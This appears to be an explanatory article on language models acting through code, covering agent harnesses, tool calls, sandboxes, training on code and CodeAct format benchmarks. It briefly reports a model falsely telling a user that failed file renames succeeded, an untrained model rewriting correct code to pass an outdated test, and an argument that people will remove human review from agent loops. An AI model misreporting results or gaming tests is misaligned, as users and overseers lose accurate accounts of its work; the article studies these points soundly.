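# Writing code as a way for language models to act

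## Actions, programs and feedback

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself, it cannot open a file, click a button or move a robot arm. To make these things possible, developers connect it to software that reads the model's output, carries out the operation the output describes and sends back a report of what happened. When a model works this way over many rounds towards a goal, researchers call the model and software together an agent.

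A language model can request one operation at a time, reading each result before requesting the next, or it can write a program that performs many operations in a row and read the result when the program finishes. CodeAct, an agent that writes Python where others send single requests, takes the second approach, as do systems in which a model writes control programs for robot arms. A program is quick because it doesn't have to wait for the model between steps, but this means the model must decide beforehand what the program will do if a step goes wrong. The central question about code as a way of acting is which decisions the model can make while writing the program and which must wait for the results of running it.

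### The agent loop

The software around a model is called its harness. Its parts include the tools, the memory, the permissions and the loop that runs the model repeatedly (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Code as Agent Harness*). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a typical loop, the one inside Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming work. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and runs the model on it. If the model outputs a message to the user, the loop stops. If it outputs a request, such as to list the files in a folder, the harness carries it out, appends the model's request and the result to the prompt, and runs the model on the longer prompt.

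The model can get information about the effects of its action only from what the harness appends. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe this cycle mathematically. At step t, the environment is in a state S_t, and the agent receives an observation O_t that covers only part of it. The agent combines O_t with its memory, reasons, and picks an action A_t. The environment then moves to a new state S_{t+1} and returns feedback. The gap between O_t and S_t causes a lot of trouble in practice. Fu and colleagues point out that a robot can try to grasp an object beyond its reach without any error message appearing. Unless the harness also returns a picture or a sensor reading, the model cannot tell that the grasp failed.

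A turn is one pass in which the model reads what has happened and writes its next output. Bolin uses the word more broadly, for everything between a user's message and the final reply, which can include hundreds of requests. The narrower sense is more useful for counting because each turn is one run of the model.

### Tool calls, programs and sandboxes

The plainest kind of request is a tool call. A tool is a function in ordinary software, such as one that looks up the weather, and the tool call names the function and supplies its arguments. Models usually write tool calls in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a text format for labelled values that nearly every programming language can read. A request for the weather in New York looks like this:

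```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "New York"}}
```

OpenAI's developer guide divides the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call, and the application runs the matching function and sends the output back in a second request. The model then writes its reply or makes further calls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that the model cannot run developers' code itself, so every such call requires a round trip between the model and the application.

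Jia, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026), in *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling*, write the middle of this exchange as a formula, F(α) = R⁻¹(A(R(α))). Here α is the text the model wrote, R turns text into values a program can use, A is the function, and R⁻¹ turns its result back into text. When the model writes every call itself and receives every result, the arrangement is direct tool calling.

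The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard for connecting tools to agents. A developer can build the link to a database once, and any agent that follows the standard can use it. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, according to *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026). In July 2026 the project's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An agent's software sends a `tools/list` request to learn each tool's name, description and permitted arguments, and a `tools/call` request to run one. In an example from the specification page, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the server answers a weather request with a few lines of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies.

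The protocol itself keeps no session between calls. If a tool creates a shopping basket, it returns an identifier, which the model has to copy into each later call that adds an item.

A code action replaces the series of requests with a program that the model writes and the harness runs. The program can keep the basket's identifier in a variable, repeat a call in a loop, and branch on what a call returns. The ready-made functions that the program may use are called its primitives. Code actions and direct tool calls can overlap. Codex, for instance, has a tool called `shell`, which the model calls through an ordinary JSON tool call. The argument is a command for the computer to run, and that command can contain a whole program.

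Running code that nobody has read is risky, so harnesses commonly run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to anything outside. In the Codex harness, the prompt specifies which folders the model may write to, what network access it has and when it should ask the user for permission. According to Bolin, the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools that the user connects through MCP have to enforce their own limits. A program that cannot touch the user's documents might therefore still send a payment through a connected tool. Discarding the sandbox does not reverse side effects, which are lasting changes outside the program, such as a payment, a deletion or a moved object.

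### What counts as one action

An atomic action is the smallest operation that an interface lets the model request. For an agent that controls a desktop, a click is one action, even though it triggers many thousands of machine instructions as the operating system finds the window under the pointer, the browser runs the page's code and the screen redraws. Arunkumar and colleagues compare agents whose actions are structured calls, whole scripts, commands in a specially built shell, mouse and keyboard events, or motor movements. A task that takes one of these agents a single action may take another agent dozens.

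Designers also deliberately change what counts as a single action. OpenAI advises developers to merge functions that always run in sequence. For example, if `mark_location` always follows `query_location`, the marking belongs inside the query function. After the merge, the model makes one request instead of two, but it can no longer look at the location before marking it. A single tool call can also fail halfway and leave some of its effects behind, so "atomic" here doesn't mean, as it does in database work, that an operation happens completely or not at all.

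Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, has a formal account of actions made of smaller ones. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, start from the Markov decision process, a model in which an agent sees a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. To this they add the option, which consists of:

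- an initiation set I, the states in which the agent may start the option;
- a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state;
- a termination condition β, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

After starting an option, the agent picks an action according to the policy π, observes the new state s, and stops with probability β(s). If it doesn't stop, it picks another action. One of their examples is an option for opening a door. The option is available only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends when the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step. In a more general version, the policy and the stopping rule may depend on everything that has happened since the option began, so an option can have a time limit.

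A code action fits this description fairly well. Its policy is the code, including any branches. It stops at the last line, at an error that the code does not catch, or at a time limit (which the Codex shell tool accepts as an argument). Its initiation set is the range of circumstances that the model assumed while writing it. This part fits poorly, because an agent in the theory starts an option only in states in I, while a generated program will usually also run in circumstances that the model never considered.

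Sutton and colleagues describe options as closed-loop policies, in which what the agent observes on the way changes what it does next. A fixed sequence of actions, which the older planning literature called a macro-operator, is open-loop and continues in the same way whatever happens. Their test world is a grid of four rooms, where each move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and otherwise slips in one of the other three directions. A fixed list of ten moves would go exactly as planned less than 2% of the time, since (2/3)^10 is about 0.017. The options that Sutton and colleagues supply for reaching a doorway choose every move based on the agent's current cell, so a slip usually adds only a few moves.

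### Renaming twenty files

Suppose a user asks an agent to rename twenty data files to a uniform pattern, skipping any that another program is using. The prompt lists the files, and the harness has one tool, `rename_file`, which returns "done", "in use" or some other message.

With direct tool calling, the model requests the first rename, reads the result, requests the second, and so on. This takes twenty turns, plus one for the final report. When a result reads "in use", the model decides to skip that file. Many models can also put several calls into one output, so all twenty requests can go out in a single turn, but the model then writes the twentieth request before seeing the result of the first.

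As a code action, the job might look like this:

```python
skipped = []
for i, old in enumerate(files, start=1):
    result = rename_file(old, f"survey_{i:02d}.csv")
    if result == "in use":
        skipped.append(old)
print("Skipped:", skipped)
```

| | One call per turn | Twenty calls in one turn | One program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns, including the final report | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| Who chooses the new names | The model, one by one | The model, all at once | The program, by the model's formula |
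| Who detects a file in use | The tool | The tool | The tool |
| Who decides to go on to the next file | The model, after each result | The model, in advance | The model, in advance, as a rule in the code |
| Who can respond to a surprise | The model, before the next file | The model, after all twenty | The model, after the program ends |

The number of turns affects how much text the model receives, because the harness sends the whole history each time. Suppose the starting prompt is 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and each call with its result adds 100. Over 21 turns the model receives 126,000 tokens. With the program it receives about 10,300 over two turns, if the code and its output come to 300. Bolin acknowledges that the data Codex sends grows with the square of the conversation's length. The computation can grow more slowly, roughly in proportion to the length, because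 each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one and the provider can reuse earlier work.

Suppose the folder is read-only, so `rename_file` returns "permission denied" every time. With one call per turn, the model sees this error after the first file and can stop or ask the user for access. But the program only checks each result for "in use", so it continues through all the files and prints an empty list of skipped files. The model may well then tell the user that all twenty renames succeeded, even though none did.

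The program was closed loop for the one kind of feedback that its author foresaw, and it had an if-statement to prove it. For the model the run was open loop. No result could change the model's plan until the program had ended, and by then the useful message had disappeared. Two more lines inside the loop would repair this:

```python
    elif result != "done":
        raise RuntimeError(result)
```

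Here the program's author only needs to know what success looks like, without having to guess what might go wrong. If anything else happens, the program stops and passes the message to the model. Sutton and colleagues let an option stop in the same way. Their robot arm stops when it reaches its target, and also when an unexpected event takes it outside the conditions its policy covers.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a similar rule for single tool calls. If a tool returns an error that the model could fix, such as a departure date in the past, the agent's software should show the model the error so that it can try again with a better argument. Malformed requests and unknown tool names count as protocol errors, which a model is less likely to be able to fix. The specification lets developers decide whether to pass these on, and in the TypeScript SDK, according to MCP's *Errors*, the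 model never sees them. When a program makes the call, the program receives any error first, and the model sees it only if the code passes it on.

Sometimes neither the program nor the model detects an error. On Linux and macOS, the standard rename operation replaces an existing file of the same name without warning. If the folder already holds an unrelated `survey_07.csv` and `rename_file` does not check for it, the old file is overwritten and the answer is still "done". Listing the folder first would reveal the existing file, but spreading the work over twenty-one turns would not by itself prevent the loss.

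Sutton and colleagues prove that an agent that keeps checking its value estimates, and drops its current option whenever switching has a higher estimated value, does at least as well from every state as one that runs every option to its end. It does strictly better from any state where such a switch has some chance of arising. In one demonstration, the agent crosses an open area using seven controllers, each of which heads straight for its own landmark. Running each controller to its landmark takes 600 steps, switching early takes 474, and the best possible path takes 425.

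Nothing had failed on the 600-step route, so feedback has uses besides repair. But the agent in this demonstration checks with almost no extra work, by comparing numbers it has already computed, while a language model has to take another turn. The theorem is a good reason to check whenever checking takes little work, but it doesn't settle how often a model should use a turn to check.

### What checking is worth

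Suppose a task has n independent steps, each of which goes as the program assumes with probability p. A program that never checks the results of its steps then succeeds with probability p^n. For p = 0.95 and n = 20, this is 0.36, so the program fails nearly two times in three even though each step is quite reliable.

If the program or the model also notices and repairs a share r of the failures, each step succeeds with probability p + r(1 − p). With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, that is 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.99, and the whole twenty-step task succeeds with probability 0.99^20, or 0.82. Raising that to 0.95 would require repairing about 95% of failures. Longer tasks are still less likely to succeed. At 0.99 per step, the probability falls back to 0.37 for a task of a hundred steps.

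This idealised model illustrates a mechanism, and its figures do not describe any real agent. Real failures are often correlated. If the only possible problem is that the folder is read-only, with a chance of 5%, the unchecked program renames all twenty files 95% of the time and none of them otherwise. The idealised model also assumes that p is the same for both ways of working, although a language model that copies out twenty names by hand could make a separate mistake in each, whereas one mistake in a naming formula could make every name wrong.

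The calculation leaves out the time and money that turns take, and the benefit of finding a shorter route. Its most serious omission is the damage a failure does before anyone notices it. Using the repair share r assumes that a repair is possible, but the overwritten `survey_07.csv` cannot be restored without a backup.

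## Why skill at writing code is thought to bring a model close to agency

Even a simple program, such as one that renames twenty files, changes a user's disk when it runs. A model that can write such a program is producing text that a computer can carry out, and many researchers conclude that a model that programs well is most of the way to being an agent. They argue that a great many systems accept commands from software, that a program has much the same parts as a plan, and that a model can run its code and learn from the errors. None of these arguments depends on the others, and the evidence for the first is considerably better than the evidence for the third.

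### Reach

On 29 September 2025, Anthropic renamed its Claude Code SDK the Claude Agent SDK. The development kit is built around Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which its staff were by then also using for research, video creation and note-taking. Claude Code's harness had also begun to run almost all of Anthropic's major agents. In *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK*, Anthropic said it changed the name because the harness can run many other types of agent too.

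Anthropic's explanation is that a programmer's tools are useful for many other kinds of work. To write software, an agent has to find files, edit them and run commands in a terminal. The same abilities let it read a table of sales figures, search the web or draw a chart. When Claude's chat application makes a spreadsheet or slide presentation, the model writes a Python script that creates the file, so nobody has to build a separate tool for every feature of Excel.

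*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison, which is stronger evidence than a company's account of its own product. Seven models worked on problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biomedicine, and on tasks that involved long documents or detailed instructions. Each model worked once by writing its answers directly and once with a sandbox that had internet access, a terminal and a file editor. In one chemistry task, a model had only the names of compounds, so it installed Java and a library that converts chemical names into molecular structures. Another task called for three sentences of exactly equal length with no words in common, and a model wrote a script to count the characters and check for repeated words.

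For the six stronger models, the sandbox raised 32 of 36 scores. Among the exceptions, GPT-5 fell from 55.8 to 49.0 in biomedicine, and MiniMax-M2 fell from 73.0 to 61.3 at following instructions. The weakest model, Qwen3-4B, did worse with the sandbox in four of the six subjects.

With the sandbox, the mathematics score of the general-purpose Qwen3-4B fell from 46.0 to 32.5, while that of Qwen3-Coder, a model specialised for programming, rose from 26.0 to 41.5. This would be expected if models need coding skill to benefit from a computer, but Qwen3-Coder is also much larger, so the difference could also be due to size.

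Code can also act on some physical systems. *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the same products that programmers buy, on writing planning programs for simulated environments. But Fu and colleagues caution that raw perception, physical state and human intent are not code. A program can read a camera or command a motor, but it still has to estimate what is on the table.

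### A program as a plan

Suppose an organiser wants to invite people from a waiting list until a workshop is full, skipping anyone who has already declined. Written as a program, the plan is short:

```python
for person in waiting_list:
    if seats_left() == 0:
        break
    if not has_declined(person):
        send_invitation(person)
```

In a plan written as code, loops express repetition, the order of the lines gives the order of the steps, and if-statements hold the conditions. Each function stands for a subgoal that other code achieves. The model also has to pick a test for a word like "full", which an English plan could leave vague.

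The program would also invite the entire waiting list. Nobody accepts an invitation within the second or so that the loop takes to run, so the number of free seats never changes. The program has all the parts of a plan, but its author misjudged how long people would take to reply. The structure argument is right that code forces a model to state its conditions, but a precisely stated condition can still be the wrong one to check, or be checked at the wrong time.

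Having a model write its reasoning as a program became popular in 2022 with two techniques, PAL (program-aided language models) and Program of Thoughts. Both were aimed at questions such as arithmetic word problems. A model working in prose may set out the right steps and then multiply wrongly. With these techniques, the model writes the steps as code and an ordinary interpreter does the multiplication. According to Fu and colleagues, early work of this kind made answers substantially more reliable. However, the programs only calculated answers and did not change anything outside the interpreter.

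The 2024 survey *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand* connected this use of code to agents. It credited code with improving models' reasoning, giving them structured steps that can call outside functions, and supplying feedback when it runs. Fu and colleagues, in 2026, go further and treat code as the main medium between a model and its task. A harness can execute code and check the outcome, a person or another program can inspect it, and the code holds the state of the work from one step to the next. Inspection is very useful in the workshop example, because anyone who reads the five lines and knows how slowly people answer invitations can see the mistake before any messages go out.

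### Learning from the text of programs

Most language models learn from code during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Developers include code in this collection even for models they don't intend for programming. Its share has grown, from 4.5% of the mixture for Meta's Llama 2 to 17% for Llama 3. Experiments on this practice provide more evidence about the effect of code's structure than about the effect of feedback from running it, because the model only reads the programs.

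In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) pretrained 64 models of between 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion of mostly text scored 8.8% higher, in relative terms, on tests of reasoning in ordinary language than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text. But starting on pure code led to much worse results on factual questions. The best model on those questions started on an even mixture of code and text before moving to mostly text, and it scored 4.1% higher than the text-only model and 21% higher than the code-first model.

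The researchers also trained models from scratch with different proportions of code, keeping the total amount of training data fixed. With 25% code, reasoning improved by 3.4% and factual knowledge fell by 3.4%. With 75% code, factual knowledge fell by 31%. A model trained only on code did 18.3% worse at reasoning than one trained on no code. The quality of the code also mattered. Replacing a tenth of the code with synthetic, formally verified Python problems raised reasoning by 9% compared with the model whose code all came from the web.

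If code replaces text in the training data, a bad result might come from the code or from the missing text. To separate these causes, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, trained two series of 374-million-parameter models. In the first, code replaced text; in the second, code was added to a constant 132 billion tokens of text. They repeated each setting with five random seeds.

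They then taught the models to turn sentences into formulas. "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" becomes, roughly, `eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = cake(on = bed))`. The test sentences used familiar words and phrases in combinations absent from training. On the version of the test with simpler formulas, the fitted trend for sentences with unfamiliar structures rose by about 15 percentage points between no code and all code when code replaced text, and by about 17 when code was added to the text. Arithmetic also improved, though it peaked at 40 to 50% code when code replaced text.

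Models trained on more code were less accurate at other tasks, which included turning active sentences into passive ones, working out what a speaker had implied, and answering general-knowledge questions such as how many legs a horse has. Across all the multiple-choice tasks in the displacement series, code significantly raised the upper quartile of the effects and widened their spread, but did not significantly change the mean.

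*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) proposes that training on code may help a small model write tool calls by making their syntax familiar. Braces, colons and quoted names are common in code and rare in prose, so a model trained on 65% code already assigns them a high probability, and it has also seen countless examples of balanced brackets. Petty and colleagues tested a similar idea and found almost no effect. Training on more code did not generally lead their models to produce more formulas with balanced parentheses, and the models improved instead by putting the right words in the right places. Both results can hold, because Petty and colleagues trained their models on the formula format before testing them, while the tool-call explanation concerns a model's habits before it has been taught a format. Whether code is a better format for tool calls is a separate question, about which CodeAct's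 designers have made their own claims.

The earlier *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that models with 4.2 billion parameters could take up to half their training data from Python without losing performance on language tasks. They also became much better at bAbI, a set of short stories with questions about things like who is where. This effect is perhaps closer to agency, because an agent has to keep track of such facts all the time. The gains were less clear with a second text collection, probably because it already contained some code.

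None of these models was tested as an agent, and all are far smaller than the models used in today's agents. The experiments support a modest form of the structure argument. Training on code helps a model produce formal output and keep track of changing facts, but too much code leaves it with less of the knowledge that an agent would also need.

### Learning from programs that run

The full training argument is about reinforcement learning, which requires a score for each of the model's attempts at a task. Code is convenient because tests can score thousands of attempts without a human judge.

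Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, show how test results become a learning signal. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks: 1,000 requests for changes to real software projects and 700 jobs on a command line. The model attempted each task eight times. For a software project, the reward for one attempt was

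R = g × (share of new requirements' checks passed),

where g is 1 if every test of the software's existing behaviour still passes and 0 if any fails. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 new checks earns 0.25. One that passes all 12 but breaks an old feature earns nothing.

Training then favours attempts that scored above the average of their group of eight. If the reward were pass or fail, the model would learn nothing from a group in which all eight failed, and for a task with a 5% success rate that happens about two times in three (0.95^8 ≈ 0.66). Partial credit lets the model learn from tasks it can't yet finish.

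After training, the model did better on all six outside benchmarks the researchers tried. Its success rate on DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing software, rose from 31.0% to 43.4%, and the median number of steps per task fell from 150 to 98. On SWE-Marathon, whose tasks involve hours of work on a complete system, its successes rose from 1 in 20 to 5 in 20. The researchers ran each benchmark only once, but a pooled improvement this large would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001).

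Training also changed how the model used feedback from its environment, which is of little use to an agent that tests only easy cases. One task required a feature to work for both named and unnamed functions. Before training, the model wrote code that handled only unnamed functions and tested only those, so the code passed all the model's own tests but failed the hidden ones. After training, the model started with the named example in the specification, then looked for cases that might break its code.

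All of these improvements are in software and command-line work. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) also concerns such work, and aims to make coding agents generalise across software-engineering tasks. Mehta and colleagues come closest to other kinds of work with Terminal-Bench 3, where success rose from 1.4% to 12.1%. Its tasks include science, security, hardware and media, but the agent still works by typing commands, and a program checks the result.

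The best evidence for transfer between quite different kinds of work shows office training improving coding, rather than the reverse. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, but no software engineering. Its success rate rose from 10.0% to 27.5% on new office tasks, and from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real problems in software projects. On SWE-Bench Pro, the trained model ran formal tests in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, and its patches added about a quarter as many lines as before.

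This was one training run on one model. The model was first trained to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, so the results aren't due to reinforcement learning alone, and the study had no comparison model trained on an equal amount of coding. In the companion study, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), scores on a function-calling benchmark rose by about 5 points for agentic and multi-turn tasks but fell slightly in two other categories, one of which measures hallucination. Both Surge AI projects, on coding and on office work, tested the kind of training tasks that the company produces commercially.

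Even so, the office result makes coding look less special. If practice with spreadsheets and calendars improves a model's programming, the model is probably learning something both kinds of work need, such as keeping track of what it has found out and checking that a job is really done. Mehta and colleagues similarly think the model in their coding experiment learned a way of finishing work. Cheng and colleagues also got gains in all six of their subjects, and in software engineering, by training models in the sandbox on reading tasks that had nothing to do with code. They put the background material in files, so a model had to explore the computer to find it.

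How well a training task transfers may depend on features that aren't specific to code. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents kept more of their ability in other domains after training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, or simulated science experiments than after training on online shopping or text-based household chores. In the domains that transferred better, agents received more information at each step and needed longer plans. Large software projects have both properties, which could make coding good practice regardless of the code itself. However, the comparison covered only four domains, and coding wasn't one of them. As Ritchie and colleagues point out, it also deliberately varied only the amount of information, so the link between longer plans and better transfer is only a correlation.

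It is plausible that learning to code makes a model a better agent in general, but the evidence so far comes mostly from experiments on related questions. None of these experiments tested the claim directly by training one model on coding and another on an equal amount of something else, then comparing them at tasks such as booking travel or handling customer complaints.

### Somebody has to run it

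A code generator does nothing until somebody runs its output. This fits a distinction between "tools" and "agents" that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew in the early 2010s. Both work out which action would score best, but a tool only shows the result to a user, while an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. He argued that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the execution, and that very capable AI would be much safer if they did.

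A single line in the harness, the one that passes the model's text to an interpreter, can be all that separates writing code from acting. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that economic pressure will lead people to add that line. The argument uses Amdahl's law, which implies that if a human takes up a share h of the total time, speeding up the machine can make the whole process at most 1/h times faster. Suppose a model writes a script in 10 seconds and a user takes 30 seconds to read it and run it. A model ten times as fast would cut the total from 40 seconds to 31, while removing the user would cut it to 10. As models get faster, the human step accounts for more of the delay, and the temptation to remove it grows.

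Gwern also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to look up and which experiments to run will learn more than one limited to what it is given. Gwern's short proof is that an agent can always decline to act, so it can do at least as well as a tool. As Gwern acknowledges, this assumes that the agent has learned when acting doesn't help. Acting doesn't always help. MiniMax-M2, for example, got worse at following instructions when Cheng and colleagues gave it a sandbox. But the researchers had prompted models to make full use of the sandbox, so the result doesn't show whether the model, if left to choose, would have used it only when it helped.

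Another argument, from *Tools want to become agents*, is that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend using itself as an agent, since it is one of the most capable resources its owner has. A model can write such a plan directly into code. If asked for a script to answer customer emails, it would sensibly write one that calls a language model for each email.

Gwern's economic reply is a good prediction of what has happened with coding agents. It does not show the objection is wrong, because a model plus an interpreter is a different system from the model alone, and people decide to connect them. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow them down. Checking is also more worthwhile for some scripts than others. It makes sense to spend thirty seconds reading the script that would have invited the whole waiting list, but not one that renames files in a backed-up folder.

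### Meeting a specification and choosing a goal

The other main objection is that programmers' tests reward a model for meeting a specification, while an agent in the world also has to decide what is worth doing and notice when its instructions are wrong. Under the reward that Mehta and colleagues used, a model that recognised one of twelve requirements as a mistake and left it out would lose that requirement's share of the credit. They describe their trained model as treating the specification as a contract to meet in full, which is useful when the specification is right.

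Ritchie and colleagues found failures of this sort in their untrained model. In one software task, it wrote a correct parser, then changed it to pass an out-of-date test that expected the old behaviour. In an office task, it had to calculate how often clicks on a homepage led to visits to a store. It divided the wrong way round, got rates above 100%, wrote that this was strange and carried on. After training, the model avoided both mistakes. So a model can learn to give the purpose of a task more weight than a misleading signal along the way. But the researchers chose these cases from tasks the model had newly learned to solve, so they don't show how common the improvement is. In both cases, the purpose still came from the user's prompt.

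Capability, authority and persistence are separate things. Capability is what a model could do if its output took effect, and coding skill adds to it directly. Authority is what the harness and its passwords allow. A chatbot with no tools may be able to write a program that empties a database but can't run it, while a much weaker model with an administrator's password could empty it. Persistence means continuing to pursue a goal over many steps, through obstacles and distractions. Part of it comes from the harness, which keeps running the model and, in Anthropic's kit, automatically summarises the history when it grows too long. The rest has to come from the model. In a course-planning task, the untrained model that Ritchie and colleagues studied correctly ruled out a statistics course as being at the wrong level, then put it back in later while fixing an overloaded semester.

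Code can also give a model persistence it otherwise lacks. One of Anthropic's examples is an email agent that writes a sorting rule as a small program, which runs whenever a message arrives. The program can keep sorting mail for months after the model's last turn, based on the model's judgement when it wrote the rule.

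## Is code a better format than JSON? Tests from 2024 and 2026

Any model that can write a short program can also write a tool call in JSON, so people who build agents have to choose one format or offer both. Code might work better for two reasons. Models are trained on far more Python than JSON tool calls, so they may make fewer mistakes in Python. A program can also combine many calls through loops and variables.

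Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced CodeAct in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* and tried to test these explanations separately. They compared code, JSON and a plain text format in 17 models on two benchmarks, only one of which had tasks where loops and variables could help.

### One call per request

API-Bank is a collection of requests that an assistant can satisfy by calling the right tool with the right arguments. Wang and colleagues asked for exactly one call per request, so a model had nothing to repeat and no result to store. A request to put a dentist's appointment in a calendar would lead to one of these:

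```
Code:  AddAgenda(content="Dentist", time="2026-03-02 14:00:00")
JSON:  {"action": "AddAgenda", "content": "Dentist", "time": "2026-03-02 14:00:00"}
Text:  Action: AddAgenda, content: Dentist, time: 2026-03-02 14:00:00
```

The researchers ran each call and counted it as correct if its output matched the reference call's output. Code was the best format for eight models, JSON for five and text for four.

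Wang and colleagues got very different results for open and closed models. All eight open models did better with code than with JSON, averaging 25.7% with code and 14.4% with JSON. Five of the nine closed models, including both versions of GPT-4, did best with JSON. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 got 82.7% right with JSON and 76.7% with code. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies had trained these models specifically to write JSON.

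"Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents" attributes the open models' results to their familiarity with code. But the same eight models averaged 26.0% with the text format, slightly more than with code, and they are unlikely to have seen that exact format often. Code Llama's results also fit this explanation poorly. Meta made it by training Llama 2 further on code, so it ought to have gained the most from writing Python, but its versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters did best with text. With code they scored 12.5% and 11.8%, while the Llama 2 chat models of the same sizes scored 28.8% and 38.1%. Code Llama may have been worse at following instructions, which would hide any benefit from its extra training on code. The API-Bank scores are good evidence that the open models of 2023 were bad at JSON, but much weaker evidence that they were good at Python.

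### Tasks that need several calls

For the other comparison, Wang and colleagues wrote their own benchmark, M3ToolEval. It has 82 tasks in web browsing, finance, travel planning, science and information processing, and most need several calls to several tools. In one, the model must find the current price of an item called Legendary Wand, and it has tools for clicking links, scrolling and doing arithmetic. On each turn the model either acts or proposes an answer. The attempt ends when the model gives the right answer or has used ten turns.

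The table shows results for the four strongest closed models, one exception and the two best open models.

| Model | Solved with code | With JSON | With text | Turns with code | With JSON | With text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 74.4% | 52.4% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 67.1% | 56.1% | 45.1% | 6.6 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Claude 2 | 54.9% | 39.0% | 29.3% | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
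| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 51.2% | 26.8% | 20.7% | 7.0 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Claude Instant | 20.7% | 31.7% | 24.4% | 8.8 | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Lemur 70B | 13.4% | 15.9% | 12.2% | 9.1 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 11.0% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 9.1 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

The newer GPT-4 solved 61 of the 82 tasks with code, 44 with text and 43 with JSON. On API-Bank, the same model did six points better with JSON than with code. It did better with code only once the tasks needed several calls, so that advantage can hardly come from Python being easier for it to write. This is good evidence that capable models benefit from being able to combine calls.

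The size of the advantage is harder to interpret because the JSON and text prompts limited the model to one tool call at a time. The model had ten turns and needed one for its answer, so with JSON it could make at most nine calls. It could not have completed a task that required checking a dozen web pages, which a program could easily do with a loop. Many current models can put several JSON calls into one output, so direct tool calling is now less restricted than the version CodeAct outperformed.

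The average turn counts also partly reflect how often each format failed, because a failed attempt should continue to the tenth turn under the stopping rule. If all of GPT-4's failures took ten turns, its successful attempts averaged about 4.0 turns with code and 5.4 with JSON. Code would still save turns, but fewer than the 2.1 in the published averages.

The open models were too weak for the comparison to mean much. Six of the eight never solved more than 5% of the tasks in any format. Wang and colleagues count code as the best format for 12 of the 17 models, but the 12 include one that solved nothing in any format and another that solved four tasks in each. Code was clearly ahead for ten models, seven of them closed. The researchers also trained a Llama 2 model on code actions, and it still scored zero. In the Legendary Wand task, it replied "12.34", the prompt's example of how to format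 the price, without opening a page.

CodeAct lets the model write its solution in steps. An interpreter keeps running between turns, so the model can execute one line, read the output or error message, and then write the next line. The prompt for a working version of the system includes advice to attempt fewer things at a time rather than put too much code in one block. Earlier systems often wrote a single program and failed if it did not work on the first attempt. CodeAct's scores therefore measure code combined with regular feedback, not how well a model does when it must make every decision in advance.

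### Fourteen newer models

By 2026, models were much better at both formats. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), by Patel, Sen and colleagues at the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, tested 14 Anthropic and OpenAI models released between November 2024 and July 2026. It used 309 tasks from version 4 of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard benchmark for tool calls. The researchers chose function calling as a harder test than coding. On coding tasks, *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) had found that restricting agents to code changed pass rates by less than three points.

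With JSON, the model called the tools directly. With code, it received a Python module with a function for each tool and wrote a script that called those functions. A task counted as correct only if the model made every required call with the right arguments.

Patel and colleagues report that code matched or beat JSON in 11 of 14 models. Ten models did better with code, Claude Opus 4.8 did the same with both, and three did worse with code. But the average over all 14 was slightly lower with code. The group averages below, calculated from their results for each model, show why.

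| Models | JSON | Code |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini | 81.0% | 57.4% |
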